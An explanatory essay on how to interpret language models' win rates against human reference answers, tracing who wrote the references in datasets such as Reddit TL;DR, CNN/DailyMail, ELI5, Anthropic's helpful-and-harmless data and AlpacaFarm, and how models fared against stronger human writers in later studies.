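# What it means when models beat human reference answers in alignment evaluations

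## What does it mean to beat a human reference answer?

Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, needs to measure how good a language model's answers are. A program can check the answer to a sum, but there is no answer key for a summary, a piece of advice or a reply to an open question, so researchers usually compare answers instead. They take a prompt (the text a model responds to) from a dataset and ask whether the model's answer or one stored in the dataset is better. The stored answer is called the reference answer, or a human reference if a person wrote it. The judge, which may be a crowd worker, an expert or another language model, picks the better answer. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer, with ties usually counting as half a win. A win rate of 50% means the judge prefers the model's answers and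 the reference answers equally often.

Win rates over human references now reach about 90%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.2% for a model that summarises Reddit posts, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The model has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The task comes from a 2020 OpenAI study that used human judges and found lower win rates. That study published its instructions, ratings and rates of disagreement in unusual detail, so it is useful for examining how a win rate is produced.

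### How the 2020 study worked

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted models that write good short summaries. The usual method at the time was to take a model already trained on a large body of internet text and train it further to imitate summaries written by people. A model trained this way, before any training on preferences, is called a supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues objected that imitation penalises a harmless synonym in the same way as an invented fact, and pushes the model to copy bad human examples along with good ones. They wanted to train on quality as people judge it.

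The researchers used Reddit posts to which the posters had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). After filtering, they had 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. The posters' summaries served as the references, and the researchers kept only those of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They trained supervised models on these summaries and then took three further steps.

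In the first step, contractors working as labelers compared summaries. There were about 80 of them, according to OpenAI's web page on the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The instructions gave the most weight to capturing the essence of the post, then, in roughly descending order, to clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style.

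The released collection is a preference dataset of 64,832 comparisons. A preference dataset contains prompts with two or more answers each and records which answer the judge preferred. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the study with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They report that each record contains the post's forum, title and text, two summaries and their sources, the labeler's choice, and sometimes a note or a confidence level. Many of the pairs compare a model's summary with the poster's own.

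In the second step, the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, $r(x, y)$ for post $x$ and summary $y$. Training adjusts it until the gap between two scores predicts which summary a labeler would pick:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

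Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so the researchers could set the zero point anywhere, and they chose the average score of the human references.

In the third step, they trained a policy against the reward model. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the model that acts, here the one that writes the summaries. It starts as a copy of the supervised model. It summarises a post, the reward model scores the result, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely in future. The full reward has a second term:

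$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to a summary, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the supervised model. The term lowers the reward for summaries that are much more likely under the policy than under the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards texts unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. The researchers found that optimising too hard against the reward model made summaries worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes supervised training, reward modelling and policy optimisation as the standard pipeline for language models.

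### One post, three summaries

In one short example from the paper, a 20-year-old man has a date at the beach the next day with a girl he met at a festival a few days earlier. They will cycle for half an hour to get there. He had a girlfriend for three years but says no actual dating happened. He is nervous and excited, and wants to know what to bring and what they should do.

In his own summary, which is the reference, he describes a first date after three years in a relationship, says he is terrified, and asks what to bring and do. The summary from the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters has him going to the beach on a date with a girl he met a few days before, and includes the same two questions. It leaves out that this is a first date, which is most of the reason for the post. The summary from the model of the same size trained on feedback begins "Going on my first ever date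 tomorrow, cycling to the beach", and includes a request for tips on what to do and bring and a mention that he is a bit nervous and excited.

Stiennon and colleagues chose this example because it is short, and they don't report a verdict on it. A labeler could reasonably pick the feedback model's version, which mentions the bicycles and the timing and is closer to the mood of the post than "terrified" is. But the poster's version mentions the three-year relationship, which someone giving advice might well want to know. The gap between the two is small and depends on what one thinks the summary is for.

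The paper also gives scores out of seven for other examples. For a post by a woman who had forgotten to give one employer her schedule from another job, the labeler gave the woman's own summary a 6 and both feedback models' summaries a 5. For a post by a young man unsure whether he was in a relationship, the reference got 6 overall but only 4 for accuracy, while both feedback models got 7. For a complaint about a boyfriend who played too many video games, the summaries by the poster, the feedback models and the supervised model all got 7.

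### The results

Overall, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The figure for the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model was 70% according to OpenAI, or 65% after correcting for summary length.

The supervised models learned to write what Reddit posters write, and even a perfect imitator would only tie with the posters on average, at 50%, so the 43% is not very surprising. Training on human feedback removes this limit. People can often recognise a better summary than the one the poster wrote, and a policy trained on their choices can move towards it without having seen an example. A model can therefore beat human references, but doing so is a weaker achievement than it sounds if the references are easy to improve on.

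A win rate is relative, though, so a model could reach the same 61% whether both sets of summaries were poor or excellent. The researchers therefore also had labelers rate individual summaries on a seven-point scale for coverage of the important information, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The top overall score was for "an excellent representation of the post". The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model earned it for 45% of its summaries, the human references for 23%, and the supervised model of the same size for 20%, so most summaries from all three sources fell short of it. The feedback models improved on the supervised ones on every dimension, and most of all on coverage.

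The reliability of these verdicts depends on the labelers. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the models had learned from those ratings. This time the researchers trained the labelers on a shared set of comparisons, answered their questions in a chat room, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. They then measured how often people agreed on which summary was better, where random choice would give 50%. When comparing two summaries from the same supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). In the evaluations behind the main win rates, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with one another at the same rate.

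So the labelers applied the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did themselves. The standard was still noisy, since a second labeler would have reversed roughly one verdict in four. Averaging over many posts evens out random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share, and these labelers shared a preference for longer summaries.

### Three claims in one phrase

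When a paper reports that its model beats the human reference, it may be making any of three claims. They are easy to confuse, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that this judge prefers the model's answers to these references on these prompts. A win rate measures that directly. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write it as an average:

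$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{p(y_0 \mid x)} \big[\, p(\ell = 1 \mid x, y_0, y) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, $y_0$ is the opposing answer, and the last factor is the probability that the judge picks $y$. They prove that any evaluation that respects both the recorded preferences and how often each prompt and answer occurs must take this form, up to a rescaling of the judge's probabilities. But the formula takes the judge as given and doesn't require the judge to be right. Changing the prompts, the opponent or the judge can change the win rate even if the model stays the same. The 91.2% that Ono and colleagues report and the 70% from 2020 come from the same Reddit task, but a language model judged the first and trained contractors judged the second, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

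A stronger claim is that the model's answer is better than the stored text. Supporting it takes evidence about the judge as well as the judge's verdicts. The 2020 study has a fair amount of this evidence in the agreement with researchers, the separate ratings and the correction for length. For its larger feedback model, the claim seems sound by the study's own standard, under which a good summary faithfully conveyed the post to somebody who could read only the summary. But Reddit users wrote their summaries for readers who could also see the full post, and nobody had told them that they would be marked on coverage.

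OpenAI did not claim that its model writes better than capable people can, though most readers will take the result that way. Its web page says the models "have likely not reached human-level performance", because the references were not of the highest possible quality. A side experiment in the study supports this caution. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries, some of them references and some from supervised models. Other labelers, who were not told which version was which, preferred the edited one 85.6% of the time. Evidently, the people doing the judging could improve many of the existing summaries themselves. The study did not compare the edited summaries with the feedback models' summaries, and because of the cost, the researchers did not commission a new set of careful human summaries to train on. It is therefore unknown how the models would have fared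 against good human writers in 2020.

A proper test would have humans and the AI system do the same tasks under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends this for human baselines, including the same instructions, response format and tools. It also proposes drawing the human participants from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is a sensible baseline for ordinary human ability but a low one for professional writing, so anyone who claims a model has passed "human level" has to specify which humans it was compared with.

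The same argument arose earlier in machine translation, when a team reported in 2018 that its system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the result and traced it to weaknesses in the evaluation. The professional translations contained significantly fewer errors, and the result depended on who the raters were, whether they saw the surrounding text, and how the reference translations were produced.

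The choice of reference can matter just as much in summarisation. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rank human reference summaries from five other datasets against the output of five large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries won between 66% and 90% of the pairings, depending on the model. These models are far stronger than the 3-billion-parameter model that beats Reddit posters nine times in ten. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but a reversal that large is hard to explain without considering who wrote the references.

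## Who wrote the reference answers, and how good are they?

Most of the people who wrote what are now reference answers did so for another reason, such as finishing a Reddit post, listing the main points of a news story or answering a stranger's question. Researchers later collected the text because it was plentiful and already paired with something a model could summarise or answer. Laboratories paid contractors to write other references. Some come from language models, though the papers that use them don't always say so.

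### Summaries found on the web

The Reddit summaries in OpenAI's 2020 study came from a collection of about 3 million posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, comments, updates to earlier posts and anything longer than 512 tokens, and kept only forums that a general reader could follow. That left 287,790 posts. They then dropped posts whose summaries opened with "Edit" or "Update", contained too much profanity, or fell outside the range of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 43% of the 287,790.

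The length limits kept the references close enough in length to the models' summaries for the researchers to separate the effect of length from that of quality. The limits also removed many poor summaries. Those under 16 tokens were usually bad, and the reward model scored the discarded summaries more than half a point lower on average than the ones kept. Under the reward model's formula, a summary that scores half a point lower than another would be preferred about 38% of the time. So, to the extent that the reward model's scores are reliable, the models in this study were compared with the better summaries that Reddit users had written.

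A good summary for a forum can still be a poor one for a labeler. A TL;DR appears on the same page as the post, under a title, in a forum whose regulars know what sort of post to expect. It gives a hurried reader the gist, or sometimes a punchline. It can leave out whatever the title says, and curious readers can read the rest. The labelers, however, interpreted each summary before they saw the post, so they found gaps wherever the poster had relied on context. On the seven-point coverage scale, a summary that lacked one important piece of information scored about 4, and a 7 required everything a reader would need to understand the situation.

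The rule on accuracy was stricter: a summary that contained anything not in the post, however small, could score at most 5. This is a sensible guard against a model that makes things up, but the poster was there and may add a true detail or a stronger word than the post uses. The beach-date summary, for example, says "terrified" where the post says only "a bit scared". A strict labeler could object to that, even though the poster's readers hardly would.

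Criteria that suit one kind of post can also work badly for another. Many posts in the dataset ask for advice, and the researchers told labelers to check that a summary served the same purpose as the post. But r/tifu, which supplies about 7% of the posts, is a forum for embarrassing stories, not advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of posters' own summaries from that forum. The smaller of their two reward models scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger one scored the original higher in about three quarters of cases.

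The posters were writing for a different reader, so their losses are weak evidence about how well people can summarise. The labelers' verdicts may still be right, and the posters' summaries had some value, since extracts copied straight from the posts did poorly with the same labelers.

News summaries have a similar problem, even though professionals wrote them. CNN/DailyMail, for years the more common dataset in summarisation research, pairs news articles with the bullet-point "highlights" that the two sites published alongside them. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate these references, and a very crude alternative consisting of the article's first three sentences, out of seven. The first three sentences averaged 6.23 and the references 5.54.

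Part of the gap comes from length. The copied sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314, and a longer summary can cover more. The researchers used a regression to estimate that the copied sentences would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, which is still slightly higher than the references' score. They were surprised enough to check a sample of 143 comparisons themselves. Labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher in 20 of these, and the references higher by a similar margin in only 7. Of the 20 references that scored so much lower, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained information that was not in it.

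Stiennon and colleagues found plausible causes for both faults. Editors often wrote the highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, and the dataset leaves the headlines out. The highlights were also a feature of the web page rather than a plain summary of the article, so they could include facts from elsewhere. A labeler who checks a summary against the article can't tell whether such a fact is true or invented. Because the highlights began as bullet points, the labelers were told to go easy on choppy sentences, but the references still lost. The researchers concluded that treating the highlights as reference summaries is "potentially problematic".

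On this dataset, then, a program that copies three sentences from the article without understanding it can beat the human reference. T5, a language model trained to imitate the highlights, also beat them, averaging 5.92 at almost exactly their length. T5 copied more than the human writers did. About 69% of its word pairs came from the article, against 37% for the references, and copying is a safe way to avoid omissions and unsupported facts. A model trained to imitate people can therefore beat them without writing better, if it avoids the mistakes that some of them make.

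XSum, a 2018 dataset of BBC articles, has this weakness built in. Its reference is the article's first sentence, and the model receives only the rest. Journalists often put a name, an age or a place in that first sentence and don't repeat it later, so the model can only guess at such details. A judge who reads the same shortened article would have to treat them as unsupported, and under the OpenAI rubric that would limit the journalist's sentence to 5 out of 7 for accuracy.

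### Volunteers and paid writers

The effect of the choice of human writer is easiest to see when the same model is compared with two groups of writers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model searches, follows links, quotes passages that support its answer, and writes a paragraph or so with citations. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The best system had 175 billion parameters and produced 64 answers to each question, from which a reward model picked one.

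Judges preferred this system's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Against answers by paid contractors, its win rate was 56%.

The contractors, called demonstrators, used the same browser as the model, with essentially the same information and the same possible actions. They generally had at least an undergraduate degree, and each did a paid trial of a few hours, during which the researchers checked their work by hand. Their instructions asked for relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy sources. Each answer took about 15 minutes on average. They produced about 6,200 demonstrations, which the researchers also used to train the model. Some 56 contractors supplied the project's demonstrations and comparisons, and the five most active accounted for about half.

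Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the demonstrators the more meaningful of the two, for several reasons. The demonstrators wrote under almost the same criteria that the judges applied. The judges could check claims against the quoted sources, and mainly rated whether an answer contained unsupported information and whether it addressed the core question. The judges agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. The model and the demonstrators also wrote in a similar style, which made it harder to guess which answer came from the model.

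The Reddit volunteers had none of these advantages. Many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort answers, so the top-voted answer may have had weak competition. People also go there for original, simplified explanations that they couldn't find by searching, but the judges had no instruction to reward those. Some Reddit answers relied on links, which the judges were told not to open. The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by removing the model's citations, since Reddit answers rarely have any, and by hiring new judges who had not seen the detailed instructions. But without sources, the judges had to look up doubtful claims themselves, and the difference in style remained.

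The reward model's formula puts the two results on a common scale, where a 56% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points and 69% to a lead of 0.80. If the same judges had made both comparisons, the difference would imply that the demonstrators' answers beat the top Reddit answers about 64% of the time. The judges and their instructions differed, so that is only a rough guide. The Reddit answers were not trivial to beat in 2021, since the best earlier system had done so 23% of the time.

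The 56% also needs careful interpretation. Each demonstrator submitted one answer, while the system chose from 64 using a reward model trained on the same kind of judgment that produced the 56%. The demonstrators were educated generalists using an unfamiliar browser, and a specialist would have known some of the answers already. Nakano and colleagues say that the result demonstrates "human-level usage of the text-based browser", which is a narrower claim than human-level question answering.

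OpenAI also paid people to write the demonstrations for InstructGPT, the family of models that preceded ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. The contractors then wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, and customers had typed the others into OpenAI's website.

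These writers had a harder job than the WebGPT demonstrators in one respect, because their prompts came from other people and ranged over stories, brainstorming, rewriting, factual questions, chat and summaries. They were told to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if it was too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the writers could misread what the user meant. Each demonstration is therefore one contractor's guess at a good answer for a stranger, often on a subject outside the contractor's field.

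InstructGPT's headline win rates compare it with another model, not with these demonstrations. The researchers trained a supervised model with 175 billion parameters on the demonstrations and used its answers as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the systems they were testing. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to that baseline 73% of the time. Besides serving as training data, the demonstrations only set the zero point of the reward model's scale. In the Reddit study, supervised models did worse than the people they imitated, so beating such a model by a wide margin doesn't establish that InstructGPT would beat the contractors.

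### References that no person wrote

A language model wrote the replies in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, though they can look like human answers because a person marked one reply in each pair as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a crowd worker typed a request, saw two possible replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there. The later *Constitutional AI* (2022) also describes each sample as a prompt with two "model-generated" responses. Anthropic hired professional writers for a separate comparison, but they did not write the chosen replies.

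Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, in three batches. The first batch, with 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness, used a language model trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a good assistant, without any preference training. For the second batch, of 52,000 comparisons, the system usually generated 16 drafts of each reply and used a reward model to select the best. The last 22,000 comparisons used models that the researchers retrained roughly every week on new feedback. A model that beats a chosen reply has therefore beaten the better of two attempts by a model from 2022 or earlier, and the quality of those attempts depends on the batch. The 2023 study that introduced direct preference optimisation, now a common training method, used these chosen replies as the baseline in its dialogue evaluation.

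The standard was even lower for harmlessness. Crowd workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and marked the more harmful of each pair. The other reply counts as the better one, but it can still be bad, because it only had to be less harmful than the reply it was paired with.

The selection was also less reliable than in the Reddit study. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They vetted the workers by reading samples of their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter by the quality of the workers' choices. When they checked later, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. The workers were told that "lying isn't helpful", but the researchers didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies that contained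 dead web links.

A reward model trained on a dataset without human answers can also be unreliable on human writing. One test example, written by Anthropic's researchers, asks for help in understanding the US presidential election. The better reply admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The worse one is fluent and detailed, but it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward models strongly preferred the worse reply. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had trained only on machine-written text, so a misleading answer by a person was unlike anything in their training data. If that is right, such a reward model could also misjudge human references, rating them too high or too low.

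Win rates on AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval compare one model's answers with another's. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) are open about this in *AlpacaFarm*, which introduced a set of tools for testing training methods cheaply. They assembled 805 instructions from five public test sets and compared each new model's answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They chose that model because other researchers had studied it well and because it performed about as well as the models they were training. AlpacaEval, the public leaderboard that grew out of this work, first used text-davinci-003 for comparison too and later replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo.

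AlpacaFarm takes its training data from Alpaca, an earlier Stanford project. The data consists of 52,000 instructions, each with an answer in a field named "output". The Alpaca team started with 175 examples written by people and used text-davinci-003 to generate the rest, including the answers. So the same OpenAI model wrote both the answers in the training data and the answers that models are compared against in the evaluation.

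| Reference | Who wrote it | For whom | Limits and known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | The person who wrote the post | Forum readers, who could also see the title and the post | 24 to 48 tokens after filtering; 23% earned the top score for overall quality |
| CNN/DailyMail | Staff of the news sites | Readers who had often seen the headline | Some omit key points or add outside facts; labelers rated the article's first three sentences higher |
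| XSum | The journalist, as an opening sentence | Readers starting the article | One sentence; may hold facts missing from the text the model sees |
| ELI5 | Reddit volunteers; the top-voted answer | The person who asked | Usually no citations; often little competition; lost to WebGPT 69% of the time |
| WebGPT demonstrations | Paid contractors, mostly graduates | The researchers, under nearly the judges' criteria | About 15 minutes in a text-only browser; lost to WebGPT 56% of the time |
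| InstructGPT demonstrations | About 40 screened contractors | Customers whose intentions they had to guess | Not the opponent in the main win rates |
| Anthropic's "chosen" replies | Language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Crowd workers in a live chat | Workers picked one of two; about 63% agreement with researchers |
| AlpacaFarm and the first AlpacaEval | text-davinci-003 | Whoever sent the instruction | No human author |

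### A model's answers under a human label

When a team reuses another team's dataset, it can easily lose track of who wrote the answers. Ono and colleagues tested their training method on AlpacaFarm as well as on the Reddit posts. They report both sets of results in one table, and in its caption they describe the opponent as a "human-generated reference response". That is correct for the Reddit posts, but for AlpacaFarm they used the dataset's "output" field as the reference, as they explain in an appendix. They evaluated on 2,000 prompts, the same number as in the validation set that Dubois and colleagues had split off from the Alpaca data. Text-davinci-003 therefore wrote the "human" answers in the AlpacaFarm half of the table.

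The mistake does little harm to the paper's argument, because Ono and colleagues wanted to know which training method works best, and every method in the table is compared with the same reference answers. But the label matters a great deal to anyone who uses the table to compare models with people. The method that reached 91.2% against the Reddit posters reached only 50.8% on AlpacaFarm, with a model of the same size and the same judge. The second figure is a tie with an OpenAI model from 2022, but the printed caption makes it look like a tie with human writers on general instructions.

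The supervised models in the same table fit this reading. Before any preference training, the 3-billion-parameter model won 47.9% of its comparisons on AlpacaFarm, close to the 50% expected of a good imitator of another model's answers. On the Reddit posts it won 35.6%. Preference training then added more than 55 points on Reddit and about 3 on AlpacaFarm. The identity of the writer can't explain the whole gap, because the tasks also differ greatly, and a summary of at most a few dozen words is a much narrower problem than an open instruction. Still, averaging the two columns as "performance against humans" would combine comparisons against Reddit users with comparisons against a chatbot's predecessor.

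The usual terminology makes reference answers easy to misattribute. "Reference" can mean a stored answer, the model that supplies the opposing answers, or the starting model that a policy must stay close to. Data fields with names such as "output" and "chosen" don't identify who or what wrote the answer. People helped make every one of these datasets, whether by writing the answers, writing seed examples or judging, so the description "human data" is always partly true. The only reliable way to establish who or what wrote an answer is to trace it back to the project that first produced it.

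Machine-written text can also enter a dataset without its makers' knowledge if a contractor paid to write an original answer pastes the prompt into a chatbot. This is not much of a worry for the older human references. Researchers published the Reddit summaries in 2017 and the ELI5 answers in 2019, before any widely available model could have written them convincingly. The WebGPT and InstructGPT contractors worked before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. GPT-3 already existed, so the dates can't rule out its use, but few people had a chatbot at hand. Anyone who commissions human answers today has to check that a person wrote them.

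## What happens when models face better human writers?

If weak references partly explain the high win rates, models should win less often against people who write more carefully. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on summaries. Models tied with hired writers in a study from early 2023, clearly beat human references in another from later that year, and clearly lost to them in a 2026 study.

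### Freelance writers draw level

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) first compared models with the flawed references in CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Three crowd workers judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The XSum references averaged 0.37 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect. The best of the ten language models tested, Instruct Davinci from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, averaged 0.97, but this fell to 0.77 when the researchers gave it five XSum references as examples to follow.

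The researchers then hired six freelance writers through Upwork. All had experience with blog posts, product descriptions or similar work, and had passed a trial that involved summarising five articles. They covered 100 articles, half from each dataset, with three writers on each article. The researchers asked for summaries of about 50 words, written as if for a newsletter that updates readers on the news. Unlike the models in standard XSum tests, the writers saw the whole article, including the opening sentence. They spent 12 to 15 minutes on each summary and earned $4 for it.

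Crowd workers rated 100 of the new summaries on the same scales:

| Summaries | Faithfulness (0 to 1) | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The freelancers improved on the original references by about as much as the model did. The model's ratings come from the earlier round, when it had different length instructions, so the small differences between its ratings and the freelancers' mean little.

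Zhang and colleagues compared Instruct Davinci directly with the freelancers, using summaries of similar length. The model tended to exceed the requested length, so they asked it for 25 words. Its summaries averaged 52 words, and the freelancers' averaged 53. Six raters compared 100 pairs without knowing who had written which summary. Overall, they preferred the model's summaries and the freelancers' equally often.

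The freelancers and Instruct Davinci had quite different styles. For an article about a £140,000 Hermes handbag, the original reference opens with a "rare tote" and names the brand only in its last sentence. The freelancer starts with the brand's history and explains why experts consider the bag a good investment. Instruct Davinci starts with "The article discusses a pink Hermes Birkin bag" and goes on to the price, the rubies and the bag's value to collectors. In general, the model copied much more, in stretches averaging 12 words, compared with 2 for the freelancers. The researchers expected paraphrasing to let the freelancers fit more information into the same space, but raters found the freelancers' summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time.

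Despite the tie, the raters disagreed a good deal. Agreement on their overall preferences was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some consistently favoured the model and others the freelancers, so the even split depends on which six people did the rating. One rater had also been a writer in the first round and had paraphrased heavily, yet preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time even though they copied more.

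In 2023, a model could match competent generalists who spent 15 minutes on a short news summary. That is a much stronger result than beating the original references, though these writers were not news editors and their pay gave them no incentive to revise.

### GPT-4 wins against new texts of the old kind

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, reported a more decisive result. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks: summarising single news stories, groups of news stories, dialogue and computer code, and summarising English news in Chinese. Each task had 50 texts, all from after September 2021, when the models' training data ended. For each task, two graduate students compared every pair of summaries and gave one overall verdict. They preferred the models' summaries to the human ones on all five tasks. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research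 on summarisation was no longer needed.

But they had not hired better writers. For news and dialogue, they collected recent material from the same sources as the older datasets, by the same methods. For the Chinese summaries, they put the English references through Google Translate and had a linguistics student correct the output. One "human summary" of a television broadcast consists of three headlines, the first being "Inside Sprawling Factory Fueling the Arsenal Of Ukraine's Defense". GPT-4's summary is more useful because it identifies the factory as an ammunition plant in Pennsylvania and gives its monthly output. But the human text reads like a list of what is coming up on the programme, and its writer may never have meant it as a summary.

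Pu and colleagues also had annotators count hallucinations, meaning sentences with facts that the source text does not support. Some of these contradict the source, while others add something that isn't in it. The published percentages allow the two kinds to be separated:

| Task | GPT-4: all | GPT-4: added facts | Human: all | Human: added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news story | 8 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
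| Several news stories | 5 | 2 | 62 | 45 |
| English news in Chinese | 16 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| Code | 9 | 3 | 46 | 41 |
| Total | 43 | 17 | 151 | 107 |

The human summaries contain three and a half times as many hallucinations as GPT-4's. Without the added facts, the totals are 44 for the human summaries and 26 for GPT-4's, a much smaller gap. Nobody checked how many of the 107 additions were true. In one example, a human summary describes a death at Disneyland as the second in three months, but the article gives only "the last several months". The annotators counted this as an error, but a reporter could well have known the date of the earlier death.

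### Human summaries win in 2026

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues tested much stronger models on much harder material. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. (The leading companies have since released stronger ones.) The material came from five datasets:

- CNNSum: Chinese web novels, in excerpts of up to about 128,000 tokens
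- SciNews: research papers, for summary in plain language
- DiverseSumm: sets of ten news articles about one event
- VISTA: recorded conference talks
- EurLexSum: EU laws in 24 languages

For each of 1,820 documents, three crowd workers saw the source and six unlabelled summaries, one written by a human and five by the models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The human summaries' win rates of 66% to 90% come from these rankings.

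Human summaries led because of their content. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, depending on the model, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans on coherence. These gaps are modest on a five-point scale, so the high win rates show that the lead was consistent, though not large.

The researchers then used the five models as judges on 11,499 documents, leaving out each model's verdicts on its own summaries because model judges tend to favour their own text. The judges ranked the human summary higher in 70% to 95% of comparisons, so they favoured the human summaries slightly more than the crowd workers did. Each judge's verdicts matched the human majority on 72% to 84% of pairs.

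Better prompting narrowed the gap but did not close it. On a subset of 120 documents, human summaries won 71% of comparisons on informativeness. This fell to 66% when the models first listed the main claims and their evidence, and to 69% when they checked and revised their own drafts. The gap was wider for longer documents. On informativeness, the model judges gave human summaries a lead of 0.18 points among the shortest third of the SciNews papers and 0.54 points among the longest third.

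Liu and colleagues compared accuracy using four automated fact-checkers, which split a summary into claims and look for evidence in the source and on the web. On a scale from 0 to 1, human summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. When the researchers turned off the web search, human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher on four datasets but scored lower on SciNews, with 0.69 against an average of 0.74 for the models. People who explain research to the public often add background that isn't in the paper, which counts as unsupported when a summary is checked against the paper alone.

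The models' mistakes could be hard to spot. The researchers asked all five models to write an abstract of the study and found eight errors in the results. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, when GPT-5.4 had. Claude named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. Both abstracts read smoothly, and a reader would notice these errors only by checking the paper.

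### Who the human writers were

The human references in these datasets are very different kinds of writing. The EurLexSum references are the EU's own summaries of its laws, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) describes as human-written in each of the 24 languages. *SciNews* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects articles from Science X, a news site where researchers or their institutions contribute the text and editors revise it. For VISTA, *What Is That Talk About?* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) pairs each talk with the abstract of the paper it presents. Dongqi Liu, the first author of the 2026 study, also led the work on SciNews and VISTA.

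The SciNews and VISTA writers are better opponents than Reddit users, but they also knew more than the models did. Someone who ran an experiment can say what mattered in it without relying on a seven-minute talk, while the models had only the talk, with its slides and transcript.

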